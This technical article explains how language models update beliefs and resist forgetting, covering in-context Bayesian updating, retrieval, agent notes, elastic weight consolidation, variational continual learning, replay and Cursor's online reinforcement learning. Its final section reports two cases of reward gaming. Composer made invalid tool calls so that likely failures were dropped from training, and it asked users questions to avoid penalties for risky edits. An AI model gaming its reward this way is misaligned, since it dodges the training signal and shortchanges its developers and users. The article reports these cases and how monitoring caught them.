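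Ordinary tasks have no exact forecast to compare with, but researchers can still measure how much the order of the context matters. Changing the order of eight worked examples before each MMLU question typically moved the probability of the correct answer by 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 16 orders did not significantly change accuracy. Averaging over the order of retrieved passages had a larger effect. It reduced the loss by 0.10 per token for Qwen2.5-7B, which raises the typical probability of a correct token by about 11 percent, but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

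Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text. Small networks they trained without it gave the same forecast for every order. A language model needs some information about word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

### Training a model to imitate Bayes's rule

A developer can also teach a model to update better within a conversation. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then says which one they preferred. The user's tastes stay the same throughout, so an ideal assistant can assign a probability to each possible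 set of tastes and revise it after each round.

The study compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (9B). The first learned to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the mistakes it makes early on, when it has little evidence. The second learned from the user's true choices. On new conversations, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. The original model was near the chance level of 33 percent.

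Correct answers worked less well as training data, probably because a true choice in the first round depends on tastes that nobody could infer yet, whereas the ideal assistant's recommendation reflects only the evidence available so far.

Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either version's agreement with the ideal assistant. This tests for less than full exchangeability, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its top choice.

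Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the updated beliefs inside the network. They could read an approximate probability distribution over the user's tastes from the middle layers and overwrite it. They replaced part of the network's activity with a pattern typical of, for example, a user who cares a lot about price, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should under Bayes's rule. The score was 0.77 for the version trained on the ideal assistant and 0.52, close to chance, for the other. Editing a single place had no effect. The edits had to cover eight layers and more than 30 tokens, so the network doesn't seem to keep its belief state in any one location.

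They conclude that the better version is still "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". Most of the remaining gap came from errors in its beliefs, since applying an exact decision rule to the beliefs they had measured raised agreement only from 84 to 86 percent. The evidence comes from one narrow task and three fairly small models, but it shows that a model with frozen weights can apply something like Bayes's rule to a user's tastes if training has prepared it to.

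### Retrieved passages and stored notes

Retrieval gives a frozen model facts from after its training cutoff. A search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the context before the model answers. In the Vietnamese test, seven small models whose weights held no information about the reform answered 71 to 98 percent of questions correctly when given an up-to-date passage.

Real document collections also contain old pages. When Phan and Nguyen supplied an old passage along with the new one, the small models gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time, and labelling each passage with its date improved the results by at most four points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5 percent of the time, though most of them are also much larger. Retrieval seems to work best when the weights aren't too far out of date.

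An agent can also write its own notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, where the agent could search about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each task four times. After each attempt, it wrote a short rule about what to do in that situation and saved it in a searchable store. In one condition it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

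| Model | No notes | Notes from pass/fail verdicts | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Its results stayed about the same without notes.

Almost all of the gain came from repeating tasks the agent had already tried. When it first tried the later tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without notes. Tablan and colleagues say that they were aiming at recurring situations, and that the tasks are largely independent of each other. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct, which it would not be at a real bank.

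Notes have an advantage over weights, or a posterior over weights, because a different model can read them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes and 17.0 percent with its own.

But a shared store of notes brings back some of the risk that freezing removed, because a false note can mislead every agent that reads it. The system in the study saves notes only after a task has ended and been judged. A bad note is easy to delete, though, once someone finds it.

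### When the context ends

Unless it keeps notes, a model loses everything it inferred during a conversation when the conversation ends. The next one starts from the same weights and an empty context, so its estimate for a coin returns from 0.8 to 0.5. Even if a thousand users correct the same mistake, the next user still encounters it unless the developer uses those conversations in a later training run.

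A note recording the counts of heads and tails is enough to update an estimate of a coin's bias later, but most conversations have no short summary that preserves everything a later update would need.

Keeping the full transcript avoids the loss but takes computation. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5, each request that reads a full context of a million tokens costs $10, or $1 if the server still has the context cached. Many systems therefore use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long context with a summary. Tablan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 percent of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow.

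## Training again without a stored posterior

Notes and transcripts leave a model's weights unchanged. To put new information into the weights, a developer has to train the model again, and the discarded posterior would have been most useful at this stage. The released weights don't show which ones the old data determined, so further training on new data alone can change any of them, and the network loses some of what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the effect first appeared in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

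A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens.

### Two weights and one new observation

Suppose the old data leave both weights, w₁ and w₂, at 0. The posterior precision is 100 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, so w₁ is known to within about 0.1 and w₂ only to within about 1. Up to a constant, the loss on the old data is

½ × ( 100 w₁² + w₂² )

A new observation then gives the sum of the weights as 1, with a noise variance of 0.01, which adds a loss of ½ × 100 × (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The exact update minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w₁ = 1/102 and w₂ = 100/102. Nearly all of the change is in w₂ because the old data barely constrain it.

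Plain gradient descent starts from (0, 0) and uses only the new loss. That loss has the same slope with respect to each weight, so both weights change by equal amounts until the new error is zero.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Sum | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new observation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact update | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.49 |
| Gradient descent on the new error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.6 |

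Both methods fit the new observation, but gradient descent raises the old loss about 26 times as much. Stopping gradient descent early doesn't solve the problem, because when the old loss reaches 0.5, the weights are only at about (0.1, 0.1), which sum to 0.2 instead of 1. The learner needs the two precisions, which the point estimate (0, 0) doesn't contain.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed storing an approximate precision for every weight. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), starts from Bayes's rule. Let A be the old data and B the new. Then

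log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − constant

The old data appear only through the old posterior, p(w | A). EWC replaces that posterior with a diagonal Laplace approximation, centred on the old weights w\*. For the precision of each weight it uses Fᵢ, the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. After a change of sign, the new training run minimises

L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w\*ᵢ)²

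where L_B is the loss on the new data and λ sets how much the old data count. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the springs are stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task.

In the two-weight example, F is (100, 1), so EWC with λ = 1 gives the exact answer. A penalty of equal strength on both weights would not give it, because the weights would still move together.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference in a real network. They trained it to read handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. With plain SGD, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the old performance but constrained the weights too much to learn the new task. EWC let the network learn each task without forgetting the earlier ones. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, published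 under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

A harder test used ten Atari games, each scored up to 1 for reaching human level. An agent without EWC never got a total above 1. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, though they didn't match ten separately trained networks. The EWC agents also had some weights reserved for each game and a store of recent play from each, so their performance wasn't due to the penalty alone.

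Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested their precision estimates by adding noise to a trained agent's weights in directions that, by those estimates, had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell about as much as it did with noise in the directions EWC allows. EWC therefore leaves some weights that the old task needs free to move, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this its likely main limitation.

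Many implementations compute Fᵢ with a shortcut that makes the estimates worse. They square the gradient of the loss on the actual training answers, and that gradient is small for any example the model already fits. After the exact update above, the remaining error in the sum is 0.0098 and the squared gradient for each weight is 0.96, but the observation actually adds 100 to each weight's precision. A later update that used 0.96 would treat the sum as almost unknown.

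Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that this is a general flaw: examples that the model fits well barely contribute to the penalty, although later training can still make the model forget them. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the same problem in classifiers. When a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to its log-odds is 0.0001, while the true curvature is 0.0099. If the model got one such example in a hundred wrong, the large gradient on that example would raise the average to about 0.0099, but a network that has memorised its training data gets every example right, so the average stays too low.

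### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, built the same recursion out of variational inference. Their method, known as VCL, keeps a distribution q over the weights. When dataset number t arrives, it chooses the new distribution to minimise

E_q[ −log p(D_t | w) ] + KL( q ‖ q_(t−1) )

This is the usual variational objective, with the previous approximation q_(t−1) in place of a fixed prior. VCL would be exact if the chosen family contained the true posterior at every step, but Nguyen and colleagues used a diagonal Gaussian, so their version is approximate. The divergence term includes a quadratic penalty on moving each weight's mean, scaled by that weight's old precision, much as in EWC. Unlike EWC, VCL learns the precisions during training instead of estimating them at the end, and it has no λ to tune.

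The table shows average accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one. In the last column, the method also kept 40 to 200 images from each task and used them to refresh its estimate before making predictions.

| Sequence of tasks | EWC | VCL | VCL with stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten versions of scrambled digits | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| Five pairs of digits | 63.1% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
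| Five pairs of letters | 71% | 92% | 96% |

In the test on pairs of digits, the network had a separate output layer for each pair and knew which one to use. When Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a single output layer in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, VCL barely beat plain SGD. Most of the remembering in the original test therefore came from the separate layers and not from the posterior.

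### How errors build up

The two-weight model shows what happens when a learner approximates the posterior more than once. After the observation of the sum, the exact posterior has the precision matrix

[ 200, 100 ; 100, 101 ]

The off-diagonal entries of 100 reflect that the data determined the sum of the weights more precisely than either weight alone. EWC and VCL with a diagonal Gaussian both discard these entries. Now suppose another observation measures w₁ as 0.5, again with a noise variance of 0.01.

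| | w₁ | w₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | 0.254 | 0.739 | 0.993 |
| Diagonal approximation | 0.173 | 0.980 | 1.154 |

The exact update raises w₁ and lowers w₂ to keep the sum near 1. The diagonal version does not change w₂, so the sum is one and a half standard deviations of noise away from the value observed earlier. The next update will start from these wrong weights as if they accurately summarized all the data so far.

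In *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) expect errors in VCL to compound because each target depends on the old data only through the latest approximation. An especially bad approximation therefore passes its whole error on. They spread the penalty over the last n approximations, which limits a bad one to 1/n of the total. On a harder version of the scrambled-digit test, their method's average accuracy stayed at about 90 percent, well above VCL's. But the new objective also includes the likelihood of recent datasets, so the learner has to keep some old data.

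*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the contrast. It defines forgetting as a failure of self-consistency, which requires that a learner's forecasts stay the same on average when it updates on data drawn from its own predictions. Self-consistency is closely related to the martingale property that language models fail to satisfy in context. The paper proves that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets in this sense, but notes that the proof doesn't cover Laplace or variational approximations.

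EWC can also count old data twice. The original version allows a separate penalty for each past task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Those weights already reflect the tasks before it. Suppose task A alone would put a weight at 0 and task B alone, with equal precision, would put it at 1. After both, the weight should be at 0.5. During a third task, separate penalties centred at 0 and 0.5 would pull it towards 0.25, because task A is counted twice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, avoid this with one combined penalty centred on the latest weights.

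Kessler and colleagues tested whether a much better approximation would solve the problem by using HMC on five simple tasks of classifying points in a plane, with a network of only ten hidden units. When they sampled the posterior for all five tasks together, the network classified every test point correctly, so a suitable posterior exists. They then took the tasks in order, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the HMC samples after each one and using the mixture as the next prior. The network still forgot the earlier tasks, and it did little better than VCL with one output layer.

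They blame the mixture, which gave too little probability to regions of weight space that later tasks needed. A sampler produces a finite list of points, and the next update needs a density everywhere, including where the old posterior was low but not negligible. Even in a network this small, estimating that density was harder than getting good samples.

Even exact updating gives a bad result when the model is wrong, as it did with the swapped coin. In a similar case from Kessler and colleagues, a learner assumes one fixed mean and receives 110 observations from a source centred at −1, then 110 from a source centred at +1. The exact posterior settles near 0, which fits neither source.

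### Penalties on language models

EWC needs a frozen copy of the old weights and one precision per weight, so it takes about three times the memory of the model alone, as Zheng and colleagues note. For 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 42 gigabytes instead of 14. The extra memory is a nuisance but manageable, whereas a full covariance matrix would be too large to store.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) obtains the precisions with less computation by reusing the average squared gradients that an Adam-style optimiser has already calculated. In all three of its continual-learning tests, this method did slightly better than a separate Fisher estimate, and both did much better than penalising all parameters equally. Published models usually come without those averages, so an outsider has to estimate the precisions from other data.

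Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, wanted to improve the Lithuanian of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights but didn't have Google's training data. They estimated Fᵢ from MMLU questions, then trained all the weights on Lithuanian web text. Without EWC, accuracy dropped sharply, and even in Lithuanian it was often lower than the original model's. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks, and its Lithuanian scores improved on five.

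The strength of the penalty was far from what Bayes's rule would suggest. If the loss and the precisions are both averages per example, λ should be the ratio of old examples to new ones. Šliogeris and colleagues tried values from 100 to a trillion. The model kept its ability to solve mathematics problems only when λ was above about a million, and above about 100 billion it hardly learned anything. The squared-gradient shortcut may partly explain why λ had to be so large, because it makes the precisions too small. They didn't compare EWC with other methods, and they tested only one update, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty would work over years of releases.

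Zheng and colleagues combined EWC with LoRA. They trained one adapter per task, penalised the change it made to the full weight matrix, and then merged it into the base model. Memory use stays constant as tasks are added. On an image benchmark, accuracy after the last task was 87.9 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for plain LoRA. Calculating separate precisions for the adapter's two thin matrices gave only 86.4 percent, because the effect of an entry in one matrix depends on the other.

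*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same information before training starts. It scores candidate texts by whether their gradients point in directions where the pretrained model is sensitive, and uses the scores to build the new training set.

There is less to report on VCL. The variational adapters of Cong and colleagues come close to it, because training them already produces a mean and a variance for each adapter weight. But their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which a developer would have to replace with the distribution from the previous round.

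### Keeping the data instead of the posterior

A developer who has kept the old data does not need a stored posterior to summarize it. The developer can train a new model from scratch on all the data, or use replay, which continues training from the old weights on a mix of old and new examples.

Replay works well in the two-weight model. Suppose the old precisions came from 100 observations of w₁ and one of w₂, each with a noise variance of 1. Training on all 101 and the new observation gives the exact answer. If the developer instead replays ten of the old observations at random and counts each ten times, the sample will probably miss the one observation of w₂. If it does, training ends at (0, 1), where the old loss is 0.50, only slightly higher than the 0.49 after the exact update. Anything the old data determined precisely is usually supported by many examples, so a random sample will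 contain some of them.

Replaying old documents protects rare facts less well. If those documents mention someone's birthday only three times, a random tenth of them has a 73 percent chance of missing all three mentions, in which case the replayed text does nothing to preserve that fact.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful comparison of these methods on language models. They divided web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly sets and trained models of up to 3 billion weights on one month after another. They also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on all the pages up to its cutoff. The table gives the loss per token for the 3-billion-weight models, relative to a model trained on all the months together (lower is better).

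| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Month just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| New data only, falling learning rate | 440 billion | +0.058 | −0.002 |
| EWC | 440 billion | +0.055 | +0.011 |
| Half old data, falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

A loss increase of 0.082 means the model gives the typical correct token about 8 percent less probability. EWC removed a third of this forgetting. Lowering the learning rate from month to month did nearly as well, gave a better result on new text, and required no stored precisions. Replay removed all of the forgetting. It matched retraining on older text with 2.6 times less computation, and produced an updated model every month instead of every two years.

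The results of Li and colleagues suggest that updating a model often doesn't require retraining it on everything it has already learned plus the new material, although Transformer says it does. Retraining scored slightly higher on 22 general tasks, averaging 50.6 percent against 50.1 percent for the best continually trained model.

Replay improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum, where old pages are still useful, but worsened them for the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly. An exact posterior computed as if the world were fixed would have the same fault. With replay, a developer can at least choose how much old text to include. Li and colleagues tried giving every month an equal share, which protected old knowledge best, but the models learned new text poorly because its share became so small.

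A large developer has little reason to store a posterior to prevent forgetting, because storing the data is practical and works better. The case is stronger for people who can't keep the data or never had it, such as those who adapt published models. Old data may also expire, and a developer may have to delete it.

### Twenty facts in a row

Monthly updates with billions of tokens are a fairly gentle test. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to the coin example, where updates come one observation at a time. In July 2026 they taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before training the next. The main runs used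 neither a penalty nor replay.

One experiment trained a model on twenty facts, one at a time. For each fact, the model saw either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 percent of new questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements and 46 percent when trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

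A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues suggests that the effect of varied examples comes from something other than storing a fact more firmly. They taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the two parts separately.

| Training of the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

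How well the model retained the original fact depended on the later training, with no clear effect from how it had first learned the fact. This fits the two-weight example, in which the damage depends on how far the new update moves weights that the old data had fixed. Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for the size of the change, so they can't tell how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from smaller updates.

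Much of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still in its weights. The log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which rises when the model learns the fact, was tracked during training. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model later failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69 percent of the original rise remained. About 69 percent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. In many cases, later training seems to have changed which fact a question brings up without removing the old one. The evidence is indirect, because a raised probability for one sentence doesn't prove that the model could be made to use the fact again.

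Even with the better method, which used varied examples, teaching the model twenty facts lowered its average score on a small set of general problems from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Keeping successive adapters in nearly separate directions didn't clearly help. The model answered 46.7 percent of harder questions correctly with this constraint and 44.4 percent without it. When O'Neill and colleagues put the facts back into the prompt, the same damaged model answered 77 percent of those questions correctly. For a handful of isolated facts, putting them in the context window still works much better than training them into the weights.

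Some researchers want to change the network itself. The publication Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its weights during use when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, a later Google design, has layers that change at different speeds, and the largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

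### A new checkpoint every five hours

The coding tool Cursor shows how short the frozen interval can be in a commercial product. Its developers first tried frequent updates on Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain, the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and users accepted or rejected each suggestion. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

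0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

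1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Run a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, release the new checkpoint.

In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response time by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give margins of error. The tests also have to fit into a few hours, which leaves no time for the longer evaluations that developers run before a major release.

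Training on live feedback also taught Composer to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and the team originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If the model has a 20 percent chance of success on a task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a valid attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. An invalid call avoided any penalty because the example never entered the training data. The behaviour continued until the team counted invalid calls as failures.

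In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Its rate of editing started to fall steeply, which the team noticed in its monitoring, and they changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than a simulated test would, because they complain when the work doesn't get done. This is true of failures users can see, but it helps less with changes that please users in the short run.

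Frequent releases of this kind are repeated point estimation. Each cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe passes on a single value for each weight, without recording how strongly earlier feedback constrained it. The reward used in training is also not a likelihood.

Old feedback also goes out of date. The method estimates its gradient from the current model's actions, so the team needs fresh data whenever the weights change, which is why it releases checkpoints so quickly. An exact Bayesian learner could give full weight to an observation from any earlier version, because the likelihood doesn't go out of date. Microsoft's adPredictor came much closer to exact Bayesian learning, and its stored variances set the size of each step. Composer's developers have to control the step size themselves.
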